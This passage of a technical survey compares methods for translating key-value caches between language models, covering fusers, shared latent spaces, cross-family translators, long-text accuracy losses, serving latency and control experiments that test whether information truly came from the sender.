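Of the 11 points that C2C gained, about 9.5 also appeared when the sender was a copy of the receiver. The remaining 1.5 points support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the gain does not come purely from added trainable capacity, but most of the gain did not require a different model. The last row also shows that this version of the method could not replace the receiver's cache, since guessing would score about 25%.

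A stronger sender seems to contribute more. With Qwen3-4B as the sender and a more complex fuser, the 0.6B receiver's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 41.0% to 81.0%, close to the sender's 87.5%. It seems unlikely that a fuser could add that much from the small model's cache alone, though Fu and colleagues don't report the self-copy comparison for this fuser.

Written messages raised the same score only to 52.0%, but the comparison was unfair to them. The sender was instructed to describe the essential background knowledge in one sentence without giving the answer, while the cache had no such restriction and could already contain the sender's answer, as in Khare's tests. On a general-knowledge test, an answer took 445 milliseconds with a fused cache and 1,596 with a written message. C2C was still slower than the receiver alone, which took 308 milliseconds, because it adds to the work of reading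 instead of replacing it.

### A space shared by several models

Translating directly between every pair of 10 models would take 90 translators, one for each direction. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, reduce this to 20 by giving each model one network that converts its cache into a shared space and one that converts back:

$$\widehat{C}_R = T^{\text{out}}_R\big(T^{\text{in}}_S(C_S)\big)$$

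They trained these networks by having the sender process the start of a text and the receiver predict the rest from the translated cache. The models were versions of Gemma 2 with 100 to 400 million parameters. In one experiment, two models differed only in their random starting weights. The score below is prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Cache given to the receiver | First model | Second model |
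|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| The other model's, unconverted | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| The other model's, through linear maps | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| The other model's, through the largest trained networks | 3.056 | 3.076 |

The success of the linear maps suggests that training on the same data led both models to similar structures, even though unconverted entries were nearly useless. In another experiment, Dery and colleagues added a fourth model to a space built for three, and trained its networks with only two of the original models. Translation between the new model and the remaining one then worked almost as well as between pairs that had been trained together. This would be unlikely if each pair had learned its own separate way of encoding information.

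A model's loss also fell below its original level when its own cache passed through the shared space and back. Information from another model could not explain that improvement. Dery and colleagues suggest that the networks sharpen the relevant features, which would mean they do some processing as well as translating.

The approach has not scaled well when other teams have tried it. *CacheLink* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it for four pairs of models with 8 to 34 billion parameters. The approach scored close to chance on short multiple-choice tests and zero on all three long-text tests. These teams were promoting competing methods and may not have found the best settings for this one, but the gap is very large.

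### Different families and longer texts

Tokenization and cache shape usually differ between model families. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, handle these differences with several translator networks and a router that chooses among them for each token. They tested every combination of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. In the six cases where the cache came from a different family, the receiving models averaged 57.6% on three question-answering tests with translated caches, compared with 60.8% with their own.

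Some results were much worse than the average. When caches were translated from Gemma to Llama, accuracy on questions about medical research fell from 71.7% to 44.3%, even though the translated cache had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to Llama's own. The method also translates only some of the cache's layers. The receiving model builds the rest by processing the text again, so these results don't show that it could do without reading the text.

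Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing*, did skip that step. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.0% with a translated cache from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 45.7% when it read the text itself. The handoff took 138 milliseconds, while reading took 899. The scores match 51 and 53 correct answers out of 116, the number of questions in the paper's other accuracy test. If the scores do come from 116 questions, they are encouraging but limited evidence for translation between model families.

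Long texts are a problem even when both models belong to the same family. The CacheLink paper tested Heo and colleagues' linear map from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant fact in a long text.

| Length of text | Receiver's own cache | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 58% | 19% |
| 16,000 tokens | 36% | 9% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14% | 2% |

*CacheBridge* (2026), by Qu, Lu and colleagues, reports that the same kind of map lowered the 32B model's score on long HotpotQA questions from 58.4 to 35.4. The same pair of models kept 97.6% of its accuracy on short tests.

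### Why close vectors can give different answers

Scores on NoLiMa dropped sharply as the texts grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, even though the average error in the translated keys and values fell slightly. In a separate comparison, nine translators all had an error between 0.1772 and 0.1774, but their accuracy on another long-text test ranged from 12% to 26%.

Average error is a poor measure of how well a key was translated, because the receiving model uses a key only to compute its dot product with a query. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the correct key is (2, 0), so the score before scaling is 2. Translated keys of (2, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from the correct key, but the first still gives a score of 2, while the second gives 1.

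Heo and colleagues found the same problem across pairs of models. Their linear maps fitted the keys equally well for Llama 8B to 70B and Ministral 3B to 8B, and both pairs kept over 90% of their HellaSwag accuracy. In the reverse direction, Ministral kept 93% but Llama kept only 37%. Over 12 such tests, the quality of the fit did not predict accuracy (correlation −0.20), while the similarity of the attention layers' outputs predicted it better (0.57).

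CacheLink therefore starts from the linear map and trains a small network to correct it. The training aims to make the receiver predict the right continuation, with the same probabilities as when it reads the text itself, rather than to reduce the error in the vectors. In tests on the Qwen3 14B-to-32B pair, the correction changed the squared error by less than 0.4% but clearly changed which positions the receiver attended to and which tokens it predicted. The table gives averages over seven tests, three of them with long texts.

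| Sender to receiver | Sender alone | Receiver, own cache | Linear map | CacheLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 38.7 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 40.0 | 45.2 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 8B to 14B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 44.6 |
| Yi-1.5 9B to 34B | 34.3 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 37.1 |

With the linear map, three of the four pairs did worse than if the smaller model had finished the task itself. CacheLink did better than the smaller model in every pair, though by only 1.5 points in the Ministral pair.

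### When translation is faster than reading

Heo and colleagues' map took 0.28 seconds to translate the cache of a 32,768-token text from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B took 7 seconds to process the text directly, 25 times as long. CacheLink's more complex translation was still about 7 times as fast as direct processing.

Heo and colleagues had measured a 17-fold saving at 8,000 tokens. But when CacheBridge tested the linear map in a complete serving system, with each model spread over four GPUs, the handoff at that length took 2.8 times as long as reading the text again. Lee and colleagues' method took 11 times as long. In one profiled run of the linear map, the GPUs spent about 69% of the time waiting for data or for each other. Reading was also faster than in the earlier measurements, at about 0.4 seconds.

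CacheBridge shrinks the translator from 4 gigabytes to 512 megabytes by predicting each receiver head from one head per selected sender layer, instead of all eight as in the original method. It then adjusts the value maps so that the attention outputs match, and translates the cache while data is being transferred. At 32,000 tokens, the handoff took about a sixth as long as reading the text. Across five pairs of models from three families, the receivers averaged 98% of their normal quality on conversation and reasoning tasks and 103% on questions about retrieved documents.

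All these comparisons assume that the sender has already processed the text for some other reason. If the sender has to process it just to produce a cache for translation, having the receiver process the text directly would usually take less total work.

### Did the information come from the sender?

With the linear map, CacheLink and CacheBridge, the receiver never reads the text, so the information it needs for correct answers that depend on the text must have come through the cache. The linear map is the clearest evidence of shared structure, because Heo and colleagues fitted it to recorded caches from web pages and never trained it to answer questions. But they did not test whether a linear map works between model families, so the shared structure may be specific to models with similar designs and training data.

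Scores above the receiver's own are harder to interpret. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 73.3% with its own cache and Qwen3-14B scored 59.7%, but the CacheLink handoff between them scored 83.9%. Since neither model did that well alone, training probably taught the translator something useful, perhaps how to steer the receiver towards the expected form of answer. But even a linear map can exceed the receiver's score. In one 64-question CacheBridge test, it raised accuracy from 56% to 80%. The sender's cache may have held better answers, or the receiver's own score may have been low because of formatting.

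Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the system at a time.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the receiver on the same data, without a sender | The training data alone explain the gain | Fu and colleagues |
| Use the same model as sender and receiver | The translator supplies the gain | Fu and colleagues, Dery and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |
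| Send the cache of a different question | Any normal-looking cache would help | Cheng and colleagues |
| Give the relevant facts only to the sender | The receiver could have answered alone | Cheng and colleagues |

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, developed the last two comparisons mainly on a system that passes caches between copies of one model, so no translation was involved. They gave the sender four made-up facts, such as which of four nonsense names "keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked the receiver about one of them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23% to 25% with a cache containing irrelevant facts. When it received the cache for another question, about 64% of its answers matched that other question's facts, which shows that the caches carried specific information that the receiver used.

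On ordinary tests, which the receiver could solve alone, swapping in another question's cache mostly made no measurable difference. On a set of medical questions, setting the cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. A researcher who compared the real cache only with a zeroed one would have attributed the whole 14.7-point drop to the loss of the sender's medical reasoning.

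The same test on C2C's released translator detected no transfer of specific facts. C2C learned from examples in which both models read the same text, so this task was unfamiliar. Still, the result fits the self-copy comparison. With a small sender, C2C seems to work mostly by improving how the receiver uses its own cache.

Li, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 34.5% of long-text questions correctly with a cache translated from the 7B model, compared with 27.6% with its own cache. They attribute the gain to information in the translated cache, because the 1.5B model's weights had not changed. But the translator also had trained weights, which could explain the gain. The difference is also only 8 questions out of 116, which could easily be chance.

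### Impossible, costly or lossy?

One model can sometimes use another's cache, so "non-transferable" is wrong if taken literally, but it is a reasonable description of how hard the transfer is. Fitting a linear map took 47 to 87 minutes on eight GPUs, and the maps for one direction between two models took up 4 to 12 gigabytes. An engineer would probably have to fit them again after either model changed. The transfer is also lossy, mainly for exact details and long texts, where a saved cache would be most valuable.

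Sending text avoids most of these problems. Text works with any model and is far smaller than a cache. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between models, points out that a larger payload doesn't necessarily carry more useful information, because errors in matching the two models can cancel the advantage. People can also read text to check what one model sent another, which they can't do with a cache.

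Translation has a clearer advantage when there is no text to send. Dery and colleagues trained soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors that correspond to no text but make a model behave as if it had received certain instructions. They then translated the resulting cache entries for a second model. The translated prompts worked much better than random ones and nearly as well as prompts trained directly on the second model. A similar method might also work for a trained cache such as a cartridge.

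People have no equivalent of cache translation, since a listener has to rebuild a thought from the speaker's words and what they already know. Two models that exchange text do much the same. To build a cache translator, engineers have to record the internal states of both models while they process the same texts, and the translator works only for those models. A shared space is somewhat more like a common language, since a new model only needs translators into and out of it. But those translators still have to be trained for each new model, whereas a person can understand a sentence from a stranger.
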